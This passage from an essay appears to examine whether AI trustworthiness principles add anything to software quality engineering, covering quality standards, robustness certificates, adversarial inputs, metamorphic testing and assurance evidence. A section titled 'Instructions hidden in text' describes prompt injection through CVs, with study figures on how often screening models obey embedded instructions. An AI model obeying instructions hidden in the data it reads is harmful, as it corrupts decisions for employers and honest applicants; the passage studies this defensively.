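| Societal and environmental well-being | Measurement of energy and materials; trials and field studies | Resource use, and effects on the people in the study | Effects on democracy and on future generations |
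| Accountability | Activity logs; assurance cases; audits; quality management | Who did what, and the evidence for claims about the system | Who answers for harm, and redress for people outside the contract |

Existing software quality standards contain familiar terms related to privacy, transparency and accountability, but each term covers only part of what the corresponding principle requires.

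### Privacy

The quality models have long included confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read the data. A hospital can achieve this and still violate its patients' privacy. Suppose its authorised analysts search the records for people with depression and send them advertisements for a private clinic. The data remains confidential, but the patients provided it for a different purpose.

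Kuwajima and Ishikawa were surprised that SQuaRE had no entry for privacy, and suggested that demand for one had only recently emerged. They thought the addition should probably apply to all software. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, also note that privacy is not a standard software quality, but they group it with reliability and security as something engineers can handle by their usual methods.

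Engineers do have methods for estimating and reducing the risk that someone will be identified from a data set. Ahuja and colleagues describe ARX, a program that anonymises data and estimates the remaining risk. One criterion it can apply is k-anonymity, which requires each row to match at least k − 1 others on details that could identify someone, such as age and postcode. If k is 5, an attacker who knows a neighbour's age and postcode finds at least five matching rows and cannot tell which is the neighbour's. But if everyone in those rows has the same disease, the attacker still learns the neighbour's diagnosis. A stricter criterion, l-diversity, therefore requires each group of matching rows to contain at least l different values of the sensitive detail. Another, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole data set.

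Anonymising data can make it less useful, so someone has to know how much the data can be altered and still suit the task. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, researchers want to study cervical cancer screening, where the dates of birth and examination matter. They can move every date to the 15th of the month and shift the month by up to two in either direction. The virus responsible has an average latency of about three months, so Ahuja and colleagues expect these changes to preserve the pattern of disease. A software engineer would need medical advice to choose those limits.

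The European standards organisation ETSI has published 18 metrics for the quality of data in AI systems, according to *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026). Tests on real data sets found privacy risks and gender bias.

Machine learning also makes some evidence harder to get. When a patient withdraws consent, an administrator can delete their record from a database and run a query to confirm that it is gone. A model trained on the record may still retain information from it, and attackers can sometimes extract training data with carefully chosen inputs. The team therefore has to retrain the model without the record or find another way to show that the information is gone.

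By the four tests, privacy is a new property on the middle baseline, and learned components require new evidence for it. It is not specific to AI, since the hospital could have sent its advertisements using a spreadsheet. In Europe, little of any change in decisions can be attributed to the AI principles, because the General Data Protection Regulation had already imposed legal duties on companies from May 2018.

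### Transparency

Engineers already record how a system was made, which is one part of transparency. They write design documents, keep logs and describe interfaces. Much of ISO/IEC's text on transparency recommends the same for AI, along with documenting training data and performance figures. Ahuja and colleagues suggest model cards, short descriptions of a model's purpose and design that they compare to the leaflet in a packet of medicine.

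Explanation is harder for these standards to cover. Suppose a bank uses a hand-written rule that refuses applicants who have missed two payments in the past year. The programmer can find the rule in the code, and the bank can tell an applicant which payments counted. If the bank replaces the rule with a neural network, it can document the network's structure, list all its training data, log every calculation, and still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant. Kuwajima and Ishikawa found that SQuaRE already had a measure of "monitoring capability" and that techniques for explaining AI could contribute to it, but in 2019 they thought the techniques were too immature to recommend any.

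ISO/IEC's definition of transparency does not specify which information is "appropriate" or which stakeholders are "relevant". A bank might give its regulator a 200-page file and its rejected applicants a one-line letter. The bank would score well if the regulator were the only relevant stakeholder, but badly if the applicants counted too.

Once someone has decided who is owed an explanation, a team can often measure whether the explanation works. It could ask 100 rejected applicants what they would need to change to get the loan, and count how many answer correctly. This is ordinary usability testing, but the team would have no reason to run it unless it already thought applicants were owed an explanation. So the principle of transparency requires new evidence mainly for learned components, but even without them it can change a decision by making the bank explain itself to people other than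 its client or regulator.

### Accountability and the two meanings of traceability

Traceability appears in both the EU's list and software engineers' vocabulary, but Kuwajima and Ishikawa point out that its meaning differs between the two. In software engineering, traceability mainly helps people maintain a product by linking the items a project produces, so that anyone who changes a requirement can find the design decisions, code and tests that depend on it. In the EU's list, it means documenting how developers built and tested the system, to establish responsibility for the system's decisions.

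Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in May, and she complains in September. The bank's engineers can link the 3% limit on defaults to the training procedure and the tests, which is what they mean by traceability, and those links may be complete. But investigating her complaint requires knowing which version of the model scored her, what data about her it used, and what data the developers trained it on. If the bank retrained the model in July and kept no copy of the old one, nobody can find this out.

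The draft second edition of the AI quality model includes a new service model, in which CEN defines traceability as the degree to which a service's outcomes can be traced to or from users' needs. This definition is closer to the engineers' meaning. A company could score well on it without keeping any of the records that the applicant needs.

"Accountability" is similarly ambiguous. The general quality model lists it under security, in the older sense of a record of who did what. The word also appears in the note on societal and ethical risk, where it almost certainly means more than that.

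Kuwajima and Ishikawa decided that accountability in the EU's sense did not belong in the tree. They placed it on a "meta-level", as a demand for evidence that justifies the results for all the other properties. This is familiar from assurance cases. The one for the train doors laid out claims, arguments and evidence for outsiders to examine, so the engineers can fairly say that they were already doing what the principles require on auditability.

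That defence does not cover redress. Zhu and colleagues treat accountability, transparency and contestability as matters of governance. For contestability, they look for a timely process through which people can challenge what the system has done, and testing the model cannot show whether that process exists.

Some standards do deal with organisations. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reports that BSI, the British standards body, has published BS EN 18286, a standard for the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires of companies that supply high-risk systems. It covers areas including risk management, documentation and human oversight. General quality management standards, such as ISO 9001, have long required companies to have a way to receive customer complaints. But the bank is the customer of the firm that built the credit model. The rejected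 applicant has no contract with that firm, and a complaints procedure designed for customers may not cover her.

### Does a new entry make a property measurable?

An entry in a quality model is useful to a tester only if it helps distinguish better systems from worse ones. Mean time between failures does this well, but the entries in ISO/IEC 25059 vary a good deal in how well they do it.

Intervenability is among the more promising characteristics. ISO/IEC explain that operators must be able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. A team could stage 50 emergencies with a warehouse robot and count how often the operator stops it within two seconds. If the operator succeeds 46 times, the score is 92%. The standard does not specify the emergencies, the time limit or a pass mark, but the team can use its definition to decide what kind of test to design.

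Robustness is harder, because no finite set of tests can cover "any circumstances". A team has to choose a range of circumstances to test, and its results apply only within that range. ISO/IEC warn that functional adaptability does not fit a simple scale, since a system that adapts readily may reinforce its own earlier mistakes. The draft defines environmental sustainability as a state in which the ecosystem and its functions are maintained for present and future generations. A team can measure the electricity that a model uses, but it cannot score a single product against a definition that concerns the whole planet.

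The standard's entry for societal and ethical risk mitigation combines several things that a team could measure separately. For example, a bank that deletes its records of applicants' ethnicity may protect their privacy but make it harder to check whether its model discriminates by ethnicity. To report one score for the whole entry, the bank must weigh privacy against the ability to detect discrimination, and the standard provides no weights.

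Researchers have made similar complaints. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published since 2020, selected from 3,628 records. Thirteen focused on the limits of existing quality models, more than focused on any other problem. Researchers objected, among other things, that ISO/IEC 25059 lacked metrics, thresholds and test methods, did not fully cover the AI Act's requirements, and overlooked some of the people affected. ISO/IEC (2024) published separate guidance on using the model to evaluate AI systems, but have since marked it for revision.

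Several researchers have responded by proposing more entries. Hamdani and colleagues describe one proposal that adds a characteristic called "humanity" and more than 30 sub-entries to the product model, and another with 35 sub-entries for safety-critical systems. A third seems more useful because it provides formulas and test methods for the entries ISO/IEC had already added. Few of the 33 studies seriously test their proposals. Hamdani and colleagues classify only three as validation research, and say that many of the case studies took place in simulated settings rather than in industry.

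Machine learning also undermines some of the old measures, so this problem is not limited to the ethical entries. Kuwajima and Ishikawa give the example of cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. A program with 12 simple yes-or-no branches scores 13, and a higher score suggests that the code may be harder for maintainers to understand. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of calculations on every input, so it has one path and always gets the same score, regardless of its size or how erratically it behaves. The standard still includes maintainability, but this measure of it is no longer informative for the learned component.

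Functional completeness, which compares the functions that developers specified with those that are missing, is hard to measure for a different reason. Suppose a car's vision system has one learned function, detecting pedestrians. Testers show it 10,000 images and it finds the pedestrian in 9,700, so the function seems to be present. But 200 of the images show wheelchair users at night, and it finds only 40 of them. Kuwajima and Ishikawa recommend dividing the test data into meaningful groups and treating each as a separate function. Detecting wheelchair users at night would then count as missing. The engineers would have found unequal treatment by measuring completeness, which predates the AI principles, though they would still have needed a reason to make wheelchair users a separate group.

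An entry without a formula can still be useful as an item on a requirements checklist. A team that reaches "intervenability" on the list may notice that nobody has designed a way to stop the robot, and add one before anyone has agreed how to measure intervenability. The entry has then added something, because it changed a decision. Fairness and privacy work less well as prompts because each is one item in a long note, and a team can write a paragraph about labour practices under that heading without addressing either.

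## Is robustness a new requirement?

Engineers can claim technical robustness as their own more plausibly than any other of the EU's seven requirements. They were building systems to survive bad input, broken parts and rough handling long before anyone trained a neural network to read road signs. But "robustness" has since gained two more meanings, and a system can be robust in one sense but not in another.

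### Three definitions

In software engineering, a robust program works correctly even when it receives invalid input or runs under stress. If a train's speed sensor reports −40 km/h, a robust door controller treats the reading as a fault and keeps the doors shut. Developers can plan for this because they know which readings are possible.

The quality model for AI requires more, because its "any circumstances" also include unfamiliar and hostile inputs. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it is a valid image, and the system is supposed to read the sign correctly. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), a draft of that standard, classifies this kind of robustness as a new part of reliability.

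Machine learning researchers use a narrower definition that they can check mathematically. A classifier f, which sorts inputs into categories, is robust at the input x within a distance ε if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between two inputs. For images, researchers often calculate it by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The robustness formula does not include the right answer, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can satisfy it while being confidently wrong about x. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model is both correct and robust.

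No useful classifier can satisfy the formula everywhere. If a bank lends only to people who earn at least £30,000, one more pound of income should change the decision for an applicant on £29,999. A team therefore has to decide what kind and size of change the system should withstand, and for which inputs.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

For the simplest classifiers, a short calculation shows how large a change to the input must be to alter the answer. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 4, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. For the input (1, 1), the score is 7. A change of length r can move the score by at most r times the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A change that brings the score down to zero must therefore have a length of at least 7/5 = 1.4.

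The score falls fastest when the input changes in the direction opposite to the weights. Subtracting (0.84, 1.12) from the input, a change of length 1.4, gives (0.16, −0.12) and a score of zero. A change of the same length at right angles to the weights leaves the score at 7. The calculation covers every change shorter than 1.4, which no finite number of tests could do.

The same reasoning works for a neural network if we know its Lipschitz constant K, the most by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a model with two categories and a single score f(x), the guaranteed distance is |f(x)|/K. In the example above, K is 5. A deep network has many layers, and multiplying their individual limits is an easy way to find an upper limit for K. If each of ten layers can at most triple a change, the limit for the whole network is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a score of 7 guarantees a distance of only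 about 0.0001. The network may be far more stable than this method can establish.

An exact answer requires a search. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification programs can rule out most of these quickly, but Brau and colleagues explain that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

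An annual competition shows which neural networks researchers now try to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one set of tasks that uses 45 networks of 300 units each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and some never finished. Competitors now have just under two minutes for each. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. Designers shrank the two in the competition to two or three layers to make verification easier, and these networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

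Other researchers build networks that cannot magnify a change, so K is at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) reports results for networks of this kind with two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One version, trained to withstand changes of length 36/255 (about 0.14), classified 57.0% of the test images correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 41.2%. For a second version, trained for changes of length 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. The best earlier network of this type was correct and provably robust on 14.2% at that length.

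A change of length 1 is still very small. It could take one colour in one pixel from nothing to full brightness. It would shift each colour value by less than one of the 255 steps a screen can display if it were spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A sticker on a stop sign is a much larger change. Training for the guarantee at the larger distance also lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points.

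Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at comparable distances. A standard transformer multiplies parts of its input by weights that depend on the input, so there is no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change. Distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Changing "has a driving licence" to "has no driving licence" is a tiny edit that should alter a recruiter's decision, but a complete paraphrase should not.

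The competition does include one task related to the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A small network has to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?" however people phrase them, and a verifier tries to prove that it will. But a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only how the small network classifies those numbers.

Even a robustness certificate can be wrong if the software that issues it is flawed. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although the researchers could change the model's answers by altering digits within the certified distance.

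### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model produce a wrong output. Two research groups described the problem independently in 2013 and 2014. Brau and colleagues illustrate it with an ordinary image classifier that scored one category 10.2 higher than the next best. Changing the input by a length of 0.07 in the worst direction eliminated that margin.

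The nearest precedent in ordinary software is fuzzing, in which testers send a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and wait for it to crash. Fuzzing works well because crashes are obvious and random inputs often trigger the bugs that cause them. But when a classifier gets an altered input wrong, it keeps running and gives a plausible answer, often with high confidence. Random changes rarely cause such errors unless they are large, so testers have to search for the worst change.

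Repairs are also less dependable than patches to ordinary software. Researchers have often announced defences against adversarial inputs that worked against the attacks known at the time, but that others later defeated with a better search. Certificates are attractive even though they cover only small distances, because a valid proof rules out any future attack within the distance it covers.

### Shift between training and operating data

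Models can also fail without an attack. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, explain that developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the data the system will receive in use.

They suggest that developers specify the expected conditions first, and give the example of a car that drives 40% of the time on fine days, 30% on fine nights, 20% on rainy days and 10% on rainy nights. If its pedestrian detector is right 98%, 95%, 90% and 70% of the time in those conditions, its overall score is 92.7%. In a city where rainy days and rainy nights each make up 40% of driving, and fine days and fine nights 10% each, the same detector scores 83.3%. The original test result was accurate for the original conditions.

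Engineers have long dealt with machines operating outside their design limits. A crane has a maximum load, and a sensor can warn an operator who exceeds it. Carmakers set similar limits for automated vehicles, such as road types, traffic and maximum speed, which together are called the operational design domain. But a learned component also has limits that nobody chose, because they depend on what its training data contained. A team can list rain and darkness, but may not think to list pedestrians carrying surfboards. One partial remedy is to record which units in the network are active during training and raise an alarm when an unfamiliar pattern appears in use.

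### Instructions hidden in text

Language models have a further weakness because they receive their instructions and their data in the same form. An applicant might use a sentence in their CV to tell the screening system to recommend them. The equivalent in ordinary software is an injection attack, in which someone enters a database command in the name field of a web form and poorly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command.

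Language models do not yet have an equally firm separation. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. With no safeguards, the models followed instructions hidden in CVs up to about 96% of the time. The rate fell below 6% when the researchers marked off the CV text from the real instructions and stated who could change the rules. Compliance with unauthorised requests from staff fell from about 65% to 1%. These are large improvements, but an employer with thousands of applicants could not ignore a failure rate of even a few per cent.

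A system that refused every request to change a decision would be secure but not very useful. Roy and colleagues note that a human resources administrator may be allowed to waive a requirement that an ordinary recruiter cannot. Whether the system should obey depends on who is asking, so robustness here requires someone to have decided beforehand what each user is allowed to do.

### Testing without a known answer

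A tester normally compares a program's output with the correct output, but often nobody knows what that is, as with a program that predicts the weather or ranks job applicants. Software engineers had two methods for such cases before applying them to machine learning.

In differential testing, testers give the same input to several programs written for the same task and investigate any difference in the outputs. Ahuja and colleagues describe DeepXplore, a tool that generates inputs likely to produce different outputs from different neural networks. The method is less informative when the outputs match, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

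Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the new output has the expected relation to the old one. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the rule as Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)). If two inputs have the relation Rᵢ, the program f must give outputs that have the relation Rₒ. The machine learning definition of robustness is such a rule, in which the inputs are close together and the outputs must be the same.

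Ahuja and colleagues suggest using the method on a system that ranks CVs. For a hospital, a test could go like this:

1. Take a CV for a nursing post that requires a nursing licence and prefers experience in intensive care. The applicant has the licence but has never worked in intensive care.
2. Copy the CV and add two years in an intensive care unit, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Ask the system to rank the two.
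4. Report a fault unless the copy ranks higher.

Nobody has to know what score either applicant deserves. Other tests can check that irrelevant changes have no effect. For example, the system should prefer the same applicant whichever CV it reads first.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran tests like these with CVs based on 186 real job advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better-qualified applicant in 96% of pairs, and many of the other models scored below 95%. When two applicants were equally qualified, the models often picked one instead of declining to choose. Roy and colleagues found that the order in which two CVs were presented significantly affected which one a model preferred. These failures can occur without an attacker. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in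 LLM Screening* (2026) points out that equally competent people use different templates, get different help with their writing, and send files that convert to text in different ways.

Cho and colleagues did a much larger study of general language tasks. They collected 191 rules from earlier research, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 561,000 tests on three language models. On average, the models broke the rules in 18% of tests. GPT-4 did best, at 14%. The failure rate for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures are a better guide to the method than to current models.

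Metamorphic testing produces both false alarms and missed faults. Cho and colleagues examined 937 of the reported failures by hand and judged only about 60% of them to be real. In some cases, the program meant to paraphrase a sentence had changed its meaning. They also compared the results with answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. In roughly 11% of tests, the model answered the original question correctly but broke the rule, a fault that conventional testing on that question would have missed. In about 27%, the model passed the metamorphic test although its original answer was wrong, which can happen when it makes the same mistake twice.

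Developers must also fix the faults they find. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) contrasts language models with classical software, where a programmer can trace a failed test to a particular place in the code. A developer who finds that a model prefers whichever CV comes first can reword the prompt, or run every comparison in both orders and discard inconsistent answers. Either measure may leave the cause in place, somewhere among the model's billions of parameters.

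### Robustness and the four tests

Whether robustness is a new requirement depends on the baseline. It is new on the narrow baseline, because a classifier can meet a specification of 97% accuracy on test images even if tiny changes to most of those images would mislead it. It is partly new on the middle baseline. ISO/IEC had to add an entry for it, but the quality model already included security, and reliability already included fault tolerance. Little is new on the broad baseline, because a competent hazard analysis of a self-driving car would cover the possibility that someone defaces a road sign.

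The case for new evidence is much stronger. Kuwajima and colleagues checked 366 basic quantities in the older quality standards against four characteristic weaknesses of machine learning, and found problems in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations. But seven of those problems came from a lack of robustness, and these seven affected central measures such as the number of incorrect functions and the mean time between failures. If a slight change in the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one, we learn less from a count of right answers than we would for ordinary software. Developers also need to search for the worst nearby input, prove robustness where possible, or run metamorphic tests, and they need to monitor for shift after release. They can adapt some of these methods from existing ones, but researchers had to invent certificates for neural networks.

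Robustness can change decisions. A team may accept a less accurate model because it is more stable, or forbid a car to drive itself in heavy rain. Such decisions are harder to credit to the AI principles, because security researchers had discovered adversarial inputs years before the EU published its guidelines, and makers of safety-critical systems had their own reasons to act. The principle probably matters more to buyers, such as an employer choosing a CV-screening tool, who may have no safety engineers and might otherwise ask only about accuracy.

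The demand for robustness applies beyond AI. Recruiters may also favour the first CV they read, and a crane can collapse under a load its designers never intended. But learned components fail in a distinctive way. If a lending rule has a £30,000 threshold, a programmer can look it up and tell the bank exactly which applicants are close to it. Nobody wrote the boundaries between a large neural network's answers, and for most inputs nobody can yet say how near the closest boundary is.

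## Does ordinary assurance evidence work for learned systems?

Robustness was a largely familiar property that needed some unfamiliar evidence, and some engineers think the same is true of trustworthy AI in general. On this view, machine learning changes only the evidence we need to show that a system meets its requirements. A pedestrian detector, for example, has to find pedestrians whether it was programmed by hand or trained on data. To see how far this view is right, we can ask how well each of the main kinds of evidence for ordinary software works when a system's behaviour comes from training.

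### How much testing can establish

Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that running 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century. A failure-free record also gives less confidence the further ahead we predict. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate, and we know so little about that rate that we treat every value as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is n/(n + t). A system with 1,000 failure-free hours therefore has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance of completing another 10,000.

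Self-driving cars may need almost as much evidence. The rate of fatal accidents on US roads is a little over ten per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may insist on cars at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which means about one fatal accident per ten billion miles. A thousand test cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take 38 years to cover that distance once.

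Testing can support modest claims, such as one failure in a thousand uses, but only if three conditions hold. Testers must draw their cases at random from the mix of situations that the system will encounter in use, they must be able to reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the system must pass every test. Developers of learned systems often can't meet the first two conditions. Metamorphic testing works without known right answers, but it does not produce a failure rate.

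Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to measuring software by its failure rate at all. Bearings wear out at unpredictable moments, so a manufacturer can run a thousand of them and measure how long they last. Software instead fails when an input reaches a fault that has been there since someone wrote it, and the same input will trigger the same failure next time. Because inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures still look random from outside, and a statistician can measure their rate. But that rate describes a program together with a pattern of use, so it no longer applies if the pattern changes.

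### Why inspecting the design helps so much

Engineers make up for the limits of testing by also inspecting the design. If a program runs for n hours without failing, testing alone supports only about a 9% chance that it will run for another 10n hours without failing. If inspection also justifies 95% confidence that the program has no faults, testing only has to cover the remaining 5%, because a program without faults never fails. The chance of another 10n hours without a failure is then about 96%, even in the worst case, where a fault would be rare enough to escape n hours of testing but common enough to show up soon afterwards. With only 50% confidence, the chance would be about 60%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

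Strong prior confidence in a system makes testing it practical. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a new system might need to run for 100,000 hours in its first year, counting all copies in service. With that confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and 20 machines could complete them in three weeks.

It is hard to see what would justify the 95% figure for a learned component. Khlaaf explains that a model's design determines only how it learns, not what it will learn. An inspector could therefore find no mistakes in the program that trained a network or the short program that runs it, and the network could still have faults. Often we already know that it does. A detector that misses 3% of the pedestrians in its test images cannot be called "probably fault-free", however carefully its developers worked.

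### How far understanding has come

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its answers. If they could do this completely, inspectors might gain some of the confidence they get from reading ordinary code.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to explain a network fully by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that this has proved difficult, and that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within six to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith reported a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

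One of the more successful tools translates a model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers, into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the list in words and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which requires the description to carry information about the numbers, but nothing in the training directly requires the description to be true. Anthropic uses tools of this kind to monitor its deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

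Some researchers are more hopeful. Early work on image networks found single neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes much of this to flaws in the networks' design. After ordinary improvements to one well-known network, with no change to its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

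If Cammarata is right, the prospects for assurance are much better, but inspectors would still have a lot to do. Knowing what each neuron responds to is like being able to read each line of a program, and engineers who can read every line still have to show that the program as a whole meets its specification.

### Tracing, coverage and change control

Critical software needs what engineers call traceability, meaning links between requirements and code. Shaw's keynote to software engineers, *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), cites the safety specialist Philip Koopman on why machine learning disrupts this. In the usual process, the V-model, engineers break requirements down into increasingly detailed specifications, then build the parts and check them at each level on the way back up. A neural network has no such levels. If a car must detect wheelchair users at night, nobody can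 point to the weights that do it, and those weights probably help detect many other things.

A team can still trace the requirement to the training data by recording which images show wheelchair users at night and where those images came from. Khlaaf wants formal methods to extend to the data's history. This link is weaker than a link to code because it shows what the team tried to teach the network but not what the network learned.

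Tracing does not guarantee success with ordinary software either. Shaw retells a case that Nancy Leveson described 40 years ago, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement was to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The process engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as valve positions. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that added catalyst. The computer left the valve open, and the reactor overheated. The code matched the requirement as the programmers had read it. But because the requirement was written down, people could later work out exactly where the two groups had misunderstood each other.

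Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The train's door controller checks three conditions before it opens the doors, and these have eight combinations. A strict rule from aviation requires tests that show how each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here: one in which all the conditions are true, and three that each make a different condition false. If some code remains unexercised after testing, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

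A single image typically runs all of a neural network's code, so code coverage reaches 100% after one test and does not measure how thorough the testing is. Researchers have proposed counting the units in the network that at least one test has activated. This count rises gradually, but a team that finds a unit still inactive after a million images does not know which kind of image its tests lack.

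Engineers also control changes to a program by finding and retesting whatever depends on the part they altered. Shaw uses the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 to show what happens when they don't. The security company sent its customers a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused damage estimated at over $5 billion. The company had validated its code in February but treated the new file as mere data. The failure didn't depend on machine learning, and the long-established remedy is to test data that can change what a program does as carefully as code.

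Retraining a model is a much larger change of the same kind. It can adjust every weight, so engineers cannot safely decide which old test results still hold. Suppose a supplier retrains a model every month and 1,000 copies are in use. Each version then gathers about 730,000 hours of experience before the next replaces it, less than a thousandth of what the aviation target requires. The supplier could freeze the model, but its training data would slowly go out of date.

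### Which of NIST's risks are new?

An appendix to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full framework containing the seven characteristics, lists 14 risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software. NIST does not say which are new and which are increased, so the table classes a risk as new if it arises only because a system's behaviour comes from training, and as increased if ordinary software or older statistical methods already posed it.

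| Risk | New or increased? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, or no known right answer | Increased | Doctors' old predictions of lung capacity had the same flaw |
| Dependence on large, complex training data | New | Examples take the place of written instructions |
| Changes during training that alter performance | New | One change can affect every behaviour at once |
| Data that become stale or lose their context | Increased | Insurers' tables also go out of date |
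| Scale and complexity | Increased | Large programs already exceed what one person can follow |
| Uncertainty from pre-trained models | Increased | Engineers have long used parts that they could not inspect |
| Emergent abilities that fail in unpredictable ways | New | Nobody specified or wrote those abilities |
| Loss of privacy when systems combine data | Increased | Ordinary databases can combine data too |
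| More frequent maintenance | Increased | All software needs updates as its surroundings change |
| Opacity and poor reproducibility | Increased | Old, undocumented code is also hard to understand |
| Immature standards for testing and documentation | Increased | Most young technologies have this problem |
| Difficulty in deciding what to test | New | Testers have no written logic to guide them |
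| Computing costs and environmental impact | Increased | Data centres used electricity before AI |
| Side effects that only statistics can reveal | New | Nobody can follow them through the code beforehand |

All five of the new risks make it harder to know what a system will do. The risks that name a harm to people or the planet, such as loss of privacy, are all classed as increased rather than new. We should expect roughly this pattern if the new problem concerns evidence.

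Some of the entries are debatable. Readers who think a trillion weights differ in kind from a badly documented program would classify opacity as "new", which would strengthen the pattern. The entry on immature standards is partly out of date, since ISO/IEC's quality model for AI appeared five months after NIST's framework. A more serious objection comes from a second list in the same appendix, where NIST names five things that existing guidance could not do. Several concern attacks specific to machine learning, such as copying a model by querying it repeatedly, but the first is to manage harmful bias adequately. Bias concerns what a system does to people, so better evidence may not be enough to address it.

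### Guarding the model or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can't get the usual evidence for learned components, and conclude that a safe design should rely on those components as little as possible. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers seek confidence in the model itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the choice as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

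One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is flown by a neural network and is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and if the aircraft reaches the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. Engineers can assure both guards in the usual way and need to assume very little about the network. Sometimes they can change the plan to make a guard possible. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise cyclists.

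Engineers have long had to assure systems containing bought components that they could not fully inspect, such as an operating system whose supplier would not hand over the design records. They call such a component "software of uncertain pedigree". A manufacturer using one would limit what it could affect, check its outputs, and claim no credit for its quality in the assurance case. The important difference with a neural network is that its developers can share everything they have and still be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, whereas the supplier of an ordinary component usually has the source code and could be persuaded or paid to share it.

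Guards work less well when they need to perceive the world, because perception is the task engineers turned to machine learning for. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A simple guard could brake for any obstacle in front without classifying it, but it would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and it would do little to prevent a collision from the side.

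Another option is to run two different perception systems. If each misses one hazard in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. But a scene that confuses one may well confuse the other. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent, since that would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. They accept that practical systems will need some of both perspectives.

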